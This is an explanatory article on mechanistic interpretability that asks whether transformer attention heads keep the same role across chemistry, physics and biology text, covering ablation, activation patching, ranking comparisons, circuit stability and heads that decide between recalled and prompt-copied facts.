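# Do attention heads keep the same function across domains such as chemistry, physics and biology?

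## What is an attention head, and when is its role fixed?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's large language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 144 heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a model with 1,600.

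Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer neural networks into algorithms people can follow, have given many attention heads names that describe a job. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, a survey by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists heads that attend to the previous token, join the pieces of a split word, or find one item in a long document, along with dozens more. These names usually come from experiments on one narrow kind of text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) complain in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* that researchers rarely check such findings on unseen settings or tasks. It is therefore an open question whether a head that does a job on one dataset still does it when the domain, or subject area, changes from chemistry to physics to biology.

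An attention head's weights are fixed after training. The head multiplies by the same matrices whether the text is about acids or enzymes, so its mathematical function stays the same. Its function in the sense of the job it does also depends on the vectors it receives and on how the rest of the model uses its output, both of which change with the text.

### How a head works

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then reads that vector and adds the result of its computation to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own and layers can exchange information only through it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands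 in large ones, while a single head often works in 64 or 128.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions, and MLP blocks process each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the most likely to come next.

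Take a head at position i, where the residual stream holds the vector x_i. The head has four weight matrices: W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. It multiplies x_i by W_Q to get a query. For every position j up to and including i, it multiplies x_j by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

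A_ij = softmax over j of ( (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d )

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works well. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by W_O to get the vector that it adds to the residual stream:

output_i = W_O × Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

The two formulas use different matrices, and Elhage and colleagues based their analysis on this difference. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. If the attention weights A are held constant, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream.

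The vocabulary of a new subject can therefore change both which keys match the query and the input to the OV circuit.

How much a change of subject affects a head depends on the head. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that behave like tables of word associations. One entry makes "nes" more likely as the next token when the current token is "K" and "Israel" came earlier, which completes "Knesset". An entry like that goes unused in a chemistry paper. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports heads that divide in a similar way. For some, the types of the tokens and their usual co-occurrence are enough to predict the attention, while for others the target depends on a pattern earlier in the same text. Heads of the first kind are probably more sensitive to a change of subject.

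### Three ways to measure a head

Logit attribution multiplies one head's output by the unembedding matrix to measure how much that head directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) used it to find heads in a grid-puzzle model that lower a digit's score when their column already contains it. The method measures only direct effects, so a head whose output needs further processing in later layers can look weaker than it is.

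Ablation tests what a head does by replacing its output and measuring how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model.

In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt, save a head's output, and insert it while the model runs on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If inserting a head's output from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum run shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that output carries information about the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result holds only for the distribution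 of prompts it was obtained on. A result on chemistry prompts therefore does not support a claim about biology.

### One operation in three subjects

The best-understood role belongs to the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Consider three prompts on one template, and pretend that every word is a single token:

- "we weighed the sodium chloride and dissolved the sodium"
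- "we computed the angular momentum and plotted the angular"
- "we extracted the messenger RNA and sequenced the messenger"

In the chemistry prompt, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies "sodium" into the residual stream at the position of "chloride", so that position now encodes which token came before it. At the end of the prompt, the induction head forms a query from the second "sodium", and this query matches the key at "chloride". If the score there is 6 and the score at each of the other eight positions is 1, the softmax gives "chloride" about 95% of the attention. The OV circuit then copies "chloride", which raises its logit.

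If "momentum" or "RNA" replaces "chloride", and the token before it recurs at the end of the text, the same steps raise the score of the new word. The procedure depends on repetition, not on chemistry.

Good evidence that real heads work this way comes from text with no subject. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Olsson and colleagues then defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's probability. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains that random tokens remove the ordinary statistics of language, so a head cannot score well by guessing which words tend to go together.

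That test shows that a head can copy in any vocabulary when copying is the only useful thing to do, but it doesn't show that the head does nothing else in chemistry text. Olsson and colleagues allow that some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token, and a polysemantic head does several unrelated jobs depending on the input. Real tokenisers also split many technical terms into pieces, so a head that copies one token at a time has to copy each piece of a word like "chloride" separately.

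### Four senses of a fixed role

The claim that a head "keeps its role" across domains can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

A head's role is fixed in terms of **attention** if the head attends to the same kind of token in every domain. This is the easiest sense to test. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) uses an input of 50 random tokens repeated four times, and scores each head by its average attention to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. About 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. But a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its importance. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review earlier work in which heads with strong attention to neighbouring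 tokens were among the least important when removed.

A head's output is fixed if it writes the same kind of information in every domain. The online note *Attention Head Labels* points out that two heads can have near-identical attention maps and opposite outputs. One makes the model more likely to predict the name it attends to, while another, a copy-suppression head, makes that name less likely. A single head's output can also vary with the text. One head in Olsson and colleagues' 40-layer model scores 0.85 for attending to the right place on repeated random tokens, but only 0.20 for copying what it finds there. Given the same passage in English, French and German, this head attends to the matching word in the other language and, on balance, pushes the model towards the correct translation. Its attention rule is recognisably the same on both kinds of text. Whether copying a token and contributing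 to a translation count as the same output depends on how abstractly we describe the output, and every claim about domains has this problem.

A head's **importance** is fixed if removing the head does the same damage in every domain. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes heads whose importance varies. In it, Feucht, Todd and colleagues distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the word's meaning. They gave Llama-2-7b, an older Meta model, lists of ten items to repeat or translate, and mean-ablated the strongest token induction heads. Copying of nonsense tokens collapsed, but copying of English words was unaffected because the concept heads could copy those too. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. Someone who ablated these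 heads only on English word lists would wrongly conclude that they do nothing.

The same problem exists for single heads. Some models contain backup heads, which do little until another head is disabled and then perform its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that this compensation restores about 70% of the lost effect. If backups exist for chemistry but not for biology, a head that does the same thing in both will look minor in chemistry and vital in biology.

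A head has **transferable content** if its output still works when a researcher moves it into a prompt from another domain. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top concept induction heads on a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the concept but kept the output language. When they instead patched function vector heads, which carry information about the task, the output language changed and the concept stayed the same. The concept effect was strongest with about 80 heads patched together, so it doesn't show that any one of them would pass this test alone. The experiment also tested transfer between languages, not between scientific domains such as chemistry and biology.

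A hypothetical example shows how the senses differ. At the end of a quiz question, a head attends to the thing the question is about. A researcher tests it on chemistry questions such as "What type of element is sodium?" and biology questions such as "What do mitochondria produce?"

| Sense | Chemistry | Biology | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 80% on the thing in question | 78% on the thing in question | Yes |
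| Output | Raises "metal" for sodium, "halogen" for chlorine | Raises plural verbs for "mitochondria" | No |
| Importance | Ablation cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% | Ablation cuts accuracy from 90% to 89% | No |
| Transferable content | Output from a sodium question turns the answer about chlorine into "metal" | Output from a mitochondria question leaves the answer about ribosomes unchanged | No |

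Attention maps alone would suggest that the head has the same role in both subjects, while ablation alone would suggest that it is a chemistry head, even though both measurements are correct.

A head can do the same thing in two subjects but matter more in one of them. Suppose a head writes the category of an item in both chemistry and biology, and a second head in the same model does this only in biology. The first head's attention, output and content are the same in both subjects, but it matters less in biology because the second head supplies the same information there. Equal importance doesn't show that a head's function is the same, either. Removing a head could lower accuracy by 30 points in each subject even if it attends to reactants in chemistry and gene names in biology.

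### The same head, or the same kind of head

Two separate questions are often asked in the same words. One is whether a single head, say head 3 of layer 5, keeps its function across texts on different subjects in one model. The other is whether different models develop the same kind of head. Interpretability researchers call the hypothesis that they do "universality", which *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* defines as the same circuits showing up in different models. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out some computation.

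A head's address (its layer and its number within that layer) does not help answer the second question. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) observes that the number is arbitrary: if the same design is trained twice on the same data, there is no reason for head 3 to do the same job in both copies. He proposes comparing heads across models by what they do, when they form in training, how deep they sit, which other components they work with, and where they lie in the space of weights. Induction heads are similar across models by most of these measures. Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models and saw induction heads form in every one that had more than one layer.

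Trott tested heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. These heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens of training in all four sizes, though their depth in the network varied considerably more than their timing. He measured only attention, which he acknowledges does not establish what the heads do.

Other heads are less consistent between training runs. Bali and colleagues trained small models 50 times from different random starting points, then matched each head in one copy to the head in the same layer of another copy whose attention pattern was most similar on 100 prompts. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was close to the maximum of 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The middle layers also had the most distinctive heads, so a circuit that runs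 through them in one model may have no close counterpart in a retrained copy.

None of this shows whether a head keeps the same role across subjects. An induction head could appear in every retrained copy of a model and still be inactive on biology texts. A middle-layer head in one model could also do the same thing in chemistry, physics and biology but have no equivalent in any other model.

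## How can a test show that a head keeps its role in another domain?

To show that a head keeps its role, a researcher has to change the subject of the text, keep everything else the same, and measure the head again. Nobody seems to have published such a test on attention heads with matched chemistry, physics and biology prompts. The closest design comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, who compared 46 tasks across language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning in six open models. They studied single neurons in the MLP blocks, not heads, and their domains differ in the kind of task as well as the subject. Their procedure carries over to heads with small changes:

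1. Choose one function, such as looking up an item by its label.
2. Write prompts for it in each subject, with the same template and answer format.
3. Keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly.
4. Score every head in each subject.
5. Compare the rankings.
6. Remove the top heads for one subject and measure the damage in every subject.
7. Move head outputs from a prompt in one subject into a prompt in another.

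Steps 4 to 6 test whether a head's importance is fixed, and step 7 tests whether its content transfers. A researcher can test attention instead by using a different score at step 4.

### Matched prompts

Here are three prompts for the lookup function:

- "Sample A contains sodium. Sample B contains chlorine. Sample B contains"
- "Sample A contains muons. Sample B contains photons. Sample B contains"
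- "Sample A contains neurons. Sample B contains platelets. Sample B contains"

Each prompt also needs a partner that differs as little as possible but has a different answer. Changing the last "B" to "A" is enough, since the chemistry prompt should then continue with "sodium". Both prompts have the same grammar, vocabulary and length, so a head whose output contributes to the change in answer is probably involved in the lookup.

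Han and colleagues wrote between 204 and 2,664 such pairs for each task. They dropped pairs whose two prompts had different numbers of tokens and pairs where the model got either answer wrong. If fewer than 60% of a task's pairs passed, they left the task out for that model. A model that guessed would get both answers right on 25% of pairs.

The filter removes pairs the model gets wrong, because a wrong answer gives no evidence that the model performed the function. But it also changes the sample. If 95% of chemistry pairs pass and only 60% of biology pairs do, the surviving biology pairs are the easy ones, so the results should include the pass rates. Accuracy on the surviving prompts also starts at 100% and can only fall, so removing any heads, even irrelevant ones, will tend to lower it.

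### Scoring the heads

Let m be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the partner prompt's answer. Activation patching gives head h a score in subject d:

s_h(d) = average over prompts in d of [ m(intact model) − m(output of h replaced by its output on the partner prompt) ]

A high score means that the head's output helps the model choose between "chlorine" and "sodium". In a model with 1,024 heads this takes 1,024 extra runs for each prompt, so researchers often use a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

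s_h ≈ (z_h − z_h′) · ∂m/∂z_h

Here z_h and z_h′ are the head's outputs on the prompt and on its partner, and the last term is the gradient, which measures how sensitive m is to small changes in the output. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads. A head scores highly only if its output differs between the two prompts and the answer depends on that difference.

Both scores treat heads one at a time, so they miss heads that have backups. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) partly avoids this by removing a random quarter of the heads at once in each of 3,000 trials. It studied four video transformers with 384 heads each. A head's score is the average loss of accuracy over the trials in which it was removed. Any given backup is also missing in about a quarter of those trials, so the score captures some of the importance that single-head removal hides.

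A test of attention needs no answers at all. For heads that attend to the previous token, Trott averaged the attention that each token gives to the one before it:

R_h = 1/(n − 1) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

He computed this on ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and the heads behaved very consistently across them. The stories differ only mildly in subject, and the function depends only on position, so this is about the easiest case for a head to keep its role.

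### Comparing the rankings

There are two common measures of agreement. Spearman's rank correlation uses every head:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_h (r_h − r_h′)² / ( N(N² − 1) )

N is the number of heads, and r_h and r_h′ are the ranks of head h in the two subjects. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The Jaccard index uses only the top of each list. If A and B are the sets of top heads in two subjects, then

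J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

Top-k overlap and rank correlation can disagree. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared attribution patching with full activation patching on the same trials in Llama-3.1-70B. The two methods' top-20, top-50 and top-150 lists overlapped by 90% to 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. This is probably because most heads have almost no effect, so their order is close to random. Top-k overlap is the better measure for claims about the heads with the largest effects, but it depends on the choice of k.

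Suppose a model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all, and a researcher wants to interpret the overlap between the top 50 heads in each subject.

| Comparison | Heads shared, out of 50 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance (50 × 50 / 1,024) | 2.4 | 0.025 |
| Chemistry and physics | 20 | 0.25 |
| Two random halves of the chemistry prompts | 30 | 0.43 |

The overlap of 0.25 between chemistry and physics should be compared with a ceiling of 0.43 rather than 1, because the limited number of prompts makes each list of heads noisy. Two halves of the chemistry data, with the same subject, template and model, share only 30 heads, which gives an overlap of 0.43. If physics used exactly the same heads as chemistry, their lists would also share about 30 heads on average. They share 20, which is 64% of the way from the number expected by chance to 30. This suggests that the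 two subjects have most of their important heads in common.

A ranking from half of the prompts is noisier than one from all of them, so the fair comparison is between half of the chemistry data and half of the physics data. Physics may also be noisier than chemistry, so for rank correlations, statisticians set the ceiling at the geometric mean of the two subjects' split-half correlations. If the chemistry halves correlate at 0.7 and the physics halves at 0.5, the ceiling is √0.35, or about 0.59.

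Two domains can share far more heads than chance predicts and still differ by more than noise. In the example, the 20 heads that chemistry and physics share are almost 12 standard deviations above the 2.4 expected by chance, so a significance test would reject chance. Yang and colleagues compared the top 96 of 384 heads for recognising actions with the top 96 for recognising objects. They found 34 to 57 shared heads, where chance predicts 24, and rank correlations from 0.17 to 0.61. Whether 34 is low depends on how many heads two runs of the same task would share.

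The measured overlap also depends on the cut-off for counting a component or connection as important. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. The ten most important connections between components had a Jaccard index of 0.67 in every family, but the top 1,000 had only 0.35 to 0.47. Han and colleagues found that overlap within a domain was 5.4 times the overlap between domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. Part of that fall is arithmetic, since larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more. Fixing the cut-off in advance, or reporting several, prevents a researcher from picking the one that suits the conclusion.

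### Removing one subject's heads

Overlap does not show how much the shared heads matter. For that, a researcher removes the top heads of a source subject s and measures accuracy on a target subject t:

D(s, t) = accuracy on t with the model intact − accuracy on t with the top heads of s removed

The specificity ratio is the average of D(s, t) where source and target are the same, divided by the average where they differ. A ratio near 1 means that every subject depends equally on every list. Here is an invented matrix, in percentage points of accuracy lost, with a row of random heads for comparison:

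| Heads removed (50 each) | Tested on chemistry | Tested on physics | Tested on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top chemistry heads | 30 | 18 | 4 |
| Top physics heads | 16 | 28 | 5 |
| Top biology heads | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Random heads, same layers | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Each column uses one set of prompts, so the safest comparisons are within a column. The physics score falls 28 points without its own top heads and 18 points without the top chemistry heads, so the two subjects depend on many of the same heads. The biology score falls 4 points without the top chemistry heads, hardly more than when random heads are removed.

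The diagonal cells average 23.3 and the other subject cells average 9.3, a specificity ratio of 2.5. This overall ratio doesn't fit any of the pairs well. It is 1.7 for chemistry and physics alone, and 4.2 for chemistry and biology.

Biology performance drops only 12 points without its own top heads. This may be because the lookup in biology depends on more than 50 heads, because backup heads take over, or because the biology ranking is so noisy that it includes many wrong heads. Measuring the split-half overlap for biology would test the last explanation.

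In Han and colleagues' test of neurons, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 points across domains, a ratio of about 10. They never tested a task on its own top neurons, because that would almost guarantee an effect, so their within-domain figure comes from different tasks in the same domain. A test of a single function in three subjects can avoid the same problem by using held-out prompts.

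Ratios from different studies are hard to compare. In one of the six models, the ratio fell from 12.9 to 2.6 as Han and colleagues increased the share of neurons they removed from 0.05% to 5%. A ratio can also be very large because the loss in other domains, its denominator, is tiny. The ratio for language neurons was 44 because removing them lowered scores in other domains by less than half a point. Yang and colleagues removed the quarter of heads most important for recognising actions from V-JEPA, a video model. Accuracy fell by 34 points on actions and by 19 to 31 points on three other video tasks. Removing the least important quarter raised accuracy slightly on all four tasks.

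Removing heads to test their role can also mislead when the same heads score highly for two different functions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models, on tasks where the model has to work out a rule from ten examples. Heads that scored highly on one measure often scored fairly highly on the other. Accuracy fell when they removed the top induction heads. When they repeated the test but kept the top 2% of function vector heads, accuracy in models above one billion parameters fell only about as much as when they removed random heads. In those models, the larger drop in the first test was therefore mostly due to losing function vector heads.

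In the example, this means removing three groups of heads separately: the 20 that chemistry and physics share, the 30 only on the chemistry list, and the 30 only on the physics list. If removing the 30 chemistry-only heads harms chemistry performance no more than removing random heads, then "chemistry heads" is the wrong name for them.

### Moving outputs between subjects

Activation patching between subjects can detect a head that is needed in both subjects but does a different job in each. For example, the test can save the head's output at the last position of a physics prompt that ends "Sample B contains" and insert it into a chemistry prompt that ends "Sample A contains", where the right answer is "sodium".

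If the model now answers "chlorine", the head's output carried the label to look up, in a form that works in both subjects. If it answers "photons", the output carried the word itself. If the answer stays the same, the output may contain nothing that transfers, or other heads may have supplied the original label.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes two controls for patching of this kind. One patches in output saved from a prompt that follows the same rule but contains different random tokens, so any remaining effect must come from content that does not depend on particular tokens. The other patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. A prompt from another subject changes more than the first control does, since the words differ systematically as well as individually.

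A variant of the test swaps groups of heads between circuits. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares two circuits for keeping track of objects, each with its own version of a group of heads. The test replaces the group in one circuit with the corresponding group from the other, sets every head outside the resulting circuit to its average output, and measures accuracy on 100 prompts that the intact model answers correctly. The same swap would work for subjects. If accuracy on chemistry prompts stays about the same with the biology group in place, the two groups are interchangeable, even if they have no head in common.

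### Controls for the removal test

A test that removes heads needs to compare the result with removing random heads from the same layers. Removing 50 heads disturbs a model whichever heads they are, and heads in late layers affect the answer more directly than those in early layers. Pandere and colleagues removed five heads that make a model follow a false statement in its prompt, and compared them with ten random sets of five from the upper half of the network. In the base version of Gemma, a Google model, removing the chosen heads cut the rate of following the prompt by 83 percentage points, while removing the random sets changed it by about zero on average. For a second group of heads in the Llama models, the effect of removal was no larger than that of the most extreme random set.

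Random heads can also serve as a control when an experiment changes attention. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studies four heads in GPT-2 that are labeled by their attention from verbs to subjects. The experiment forces these heads to attend only to the subject or only to a distracting noun, does the same to four random heads, and compares the effects on the next word.

Han and colleagues removed the same neurons from one model in three ways. For physical reasoning, accuracy within the domain fell by 14.9 points when they replaced each neuron's activation with its value on the partner prompt, by 3.7 points when they set it to zero, and by 1.8 points when they set it to its average. All three methods reduced accuracy more within the domain than across domains, but the largest drop within the domain was about eight times the smallest.

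When researchers use mean ablation to compare subjects, their choice of prompts to average over can distort the result. If they replace a head's output on biology text with its average over chemistry prompts, the model receives chemistry background, and its performance may drop for that reason rather than because the head's contribution is missing. Averaging over the target subject, or over all three subjects together, avoids this.

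A list of top heads overfits somewhat to the prompts used to produce it. Yin and Steinhardt scored function vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the effect of removing them on 19 others. A test across subjects also needs separate prompts for scoring and removal, ideally with different nouns. Otherwise, a "chemistry head" may only be responding to words such as "sodium" and "chlorine".

Repeating the whole procedure on new samples of prompts gives error bars for every cell of the matrix and the ceiling for the overlap.

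### What can pass for a domain effect

Subjects differ in vocabulary as well as in knowledge, and this can affect which questions a test includes. Many methods need single-token answers, which rules out technical terms that split into several tokens. Pandere and colleagues started with 2,146 facts and kept 764 for Llama and Qwen after applying this filter. It removed all 703 facts about authors and company founders, because the answers are people's names, and raised the share of facts about athletes' sports from a quarter to 70%. A similar filter on science questions would favour short, common words, and could leave chemistry with a different kind of question from biology.

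Differences in difficulty between domains are harder to spot. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) scored the importance of connections between components in small models on three standard language tasks. A few connections carried most of the total importance on prompts where the model strongly preferred the right answer, but the importance spread over many more when the preference was weak. If a model's preference for the right answer is weaker in biology than in chemistry, importance will therefore tend to be spread over more heads in biology, and removing the top 50 will do less damage, even if both subjects use the same mechanism. Comparing prompts with similar values of m, the gap between the two logits, reduces this problem.

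The type of answer affects which heads a test finds, because late heads often write the answer directly. If physics questions have numerical answers and biology questions have names as answers, heads that raise the score of numbers will look specific to physics. The lookup prompts above avoid this by always asking for a plain noun.

Sentence structure may be the most serious confound. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for a single task, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by template, with heavy overlap within each group and almost no shared connections between them. Circuits also differed by template in the other tasks and in a second small model. If chemistry prompts read like lab instructions and biology prompts read like definitions, a researcher could find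 two separate sets of heads and attribute the difference to the domain. Writing the prompts for every domain in at least two templates lets a researcher compare the two effects. The domain matters only if changing it changes the heads more than changing the template does.

In tests of factual recall, the prompt may already contain the answer. For example, a model can complete "Table salt, or sodium chloride, has the chemical name" by copying "sodium chloride" instead of recalling it. If such prompts are more common in one subject than in others, induction heads will look specialized for that subject.

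Backup heads that work in only one subject can also produce a false difference. Removing heads jointly, as Yang and colleagues did, helps with this problem, as does scoring the remaining heads after a removal to see which became more important.

The last alternative explanation is shared vocabulary, since texts on one subject share words whether or not the model performs the function. Han and colleagues ran their analysis on GPT-2, which handles the words but fails at the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate formal, physical and social reasoning. This suggests that shared vocabulary alone does not produce the finer divisions, though GPT-2 probably also represents the words less well than the large models do.

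### How reliable are the scores?

The head labels that such a test starts from have statistical problems of their own. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) found in *The heads hypothesis* that studies of BERT, a 2018 Google language model that was then the standard one to study, each had their own rule for naming heads. One study called a head "local" if its strongest attention went to a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, but "syntactic" if it beat a simple baseline by 10%. In another, a syntactic head only had to beat the baseline substantially. Two studies could therefore label the same head differently even if they agreed on what it does.

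They instead used one score for all roles. For each role, they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to, then divided the head's average attention on those tokens by its average attention on all tokens. In a sentence of 20 tokens, the average over all tokens is 0.05, so a head that gives 0.2 to each listed token scores 4. A head with no preference scores 1. They assigned a role only if a significance test showed that the head's mean score over 1,000 inputs was above 3.

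The test was necessary because scores varied widely between sentences, and a few extreme values could push the average above the threshold. Suppose a head scores 1 on 90 sentences and 25 on the other 10. Its average is 3.4, which is above a threshold of 3, but the standard error is 0.72, so the head fails the test. With 1,000 sentences in the same proportions, the standard error drops to 0.23 and the head passes, although it still plays the role in only one sentence out of ten. If the sentences come from different subjects, that tenth could be all the chemistry sentences. Reporting the share of sentences in which a head plays its role, separately for each subject, would reveal this.

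Pande and colleagues also allowed a head to have several roles, which earlier methods often ruled out. On average, 71% of the syntactic heads were also local heads, since grammatically related words are often next to each other.

More recent work finds the same fragility in circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measured how much it changes with the sample. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on three standard language tasks. Across 100 random resamplings of the same data, the circuits had an average Jaccard index (a measure of overlap, where 1 means identical) of 0.56. Circuits also depend on the method used to find them. On one task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one reasonable choice of settings gave a circuit with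 a Jaccard index of 0.086 to the typical one.

Some of this variation comes from the model rather than the method. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of an effect across prompts was often about half its mean. The fast approximations were noisier. Wu and colleagues showed that a better approximation gives circuits that are at least as stable under resampling, and often more so, so researchers can remove part of the noise.

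The two groups got different results when prompts were reworded. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, higher than after resampling, while Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between some templates. This may be because Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, which could hide differences between templates. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the subject–verb task, which Wu and colleagues use to illustrate these differences.

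*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight analytic choices, using options from published implementations, in one model on one task. The resulting circuits still varied less than random circuits of the same size, scoring 0.27 against 0.42 on a measure of instability. Most of these studies examine connections, and lists of heads may be more stable. In Pandere and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, the important heads overlapped more than the important connections did.

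Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resamplings is above 0.8. Two lists of 50 heads must share at least 45 to exceed 0.8. The lists from the two halves of the chemistry data in the example share 30, so a researcher applying this standard would need more prompts before comparing chemistry with physics.

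## Do the heads that choose between remembered and copied facts act alike in every subject?

When a prompt contradicts a fact that a language model learned in training, the model can recall the fact or copy the claim in the prompt. A few attention heads strongly influence which it does. Experiments on these heads use facts ranging from capital cities to car makers, so researchers can sort the prompts by subject and compare how the same heads act in each. These comparisons are the most direct evidence on whether heads keep the same function across subjects, although hardly any of the facts are scientific.

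### A false statement and a score for every head

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, made 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false alternatives. In a prompt such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", "Google" is the copied token and "Apple" is the true token. GPT-2 small preferred the copied token on 96% of the prompts.

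They then used logit attribution to score each head at the last position of the prompt:

Δcofa = (logit the head adds to the copied token) − (logit the head adds to the true token)

The subscript in Δcofa is short for "counterfactual". If a head adds 0.8 to "Google" and 0.1 to "Apple", its Δcofa is 0.7, so it favours copying. A negative score means the head favours the true answer. In GPT-2 small, L9H6 (head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 had strongly positive scores. L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for about 70% of the network's negative contributions.

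Δcofa is a difference, so a head can get a negative score by raising the logit of "Apple" or by lowering the logit of "Google". L10H7 and L11H10 lower "Google". They attend to it, as the copying heads do, but reduce its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model, and have no special effect on "Apple". These heads therefore suppress the copied answer rather than recalling facts, which lets a true answer from elsewhere in the model score higher.

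Ortu and colleagues tested this by boosting the two heads' attention to the copied token, multiplying it by a factor α and leaving every other attention weight unchanged. If a head lowers "Google" by 1.1 and does so entirely through its attention to that word, α = 5 makes it lower "Google" by about 5.5. With α = 5, true answers in GPT-2 small rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, boosting L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8 raised them from 30% to 50%. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads cut true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

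### A head for geography

An earlier experiment raised doubts about whether such heads work outside one subject. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts about capital cities, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired 248 countries and territories with every other capital, giving 62,992 prompts.

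In Pythia-1.4b, a smaller model from the same family, they found a "memory head", L15H7, that pushed the model towards the capital it had learned. They multiplied the head's value vectors by −0.7, which reversed and shrank its output. Before the change, the model gave the copied city on 26% of prompts and the true capital on 43%. Afterwards, it gave the copied city on 86% and the true capital on 4%. Scaling the head up instead raised true answers only to 50%.

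Yu and colleagues studied what L15H7 writes by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to its OV matrix. SVD splits a matrix into channels, ranked by strength, that each read one direction in the residual stream and write another. Multiplying a written direction by the unembedding matrix shows which words the channel affects most. Many of the words for L15H7 were geographical, while those for a head that favoured copying were not. Yu and colleagues concluded that L15H7 carries geographical knowledge rather than a general preference for true answers.

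Yu and colleagues then applied the same head and factor to CounterFact. The model gave fewer true answers and fewer copied ones, and more that were neither. This failure could be due to the subject, the template or the tuning. A geography head would be expected to fail on questions about companies and dates. But the CounterFact prompts also had no question and answer labels, and their second sentence paraphrased the first ("is developed by" became "is created by"). They had also tuned the factor only on capital-city prompts.

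The word lists are also an imperfect guide to a head's effect. Yu and colleagues scaled a second memory head and got similar results, although its words formed no clear theme.

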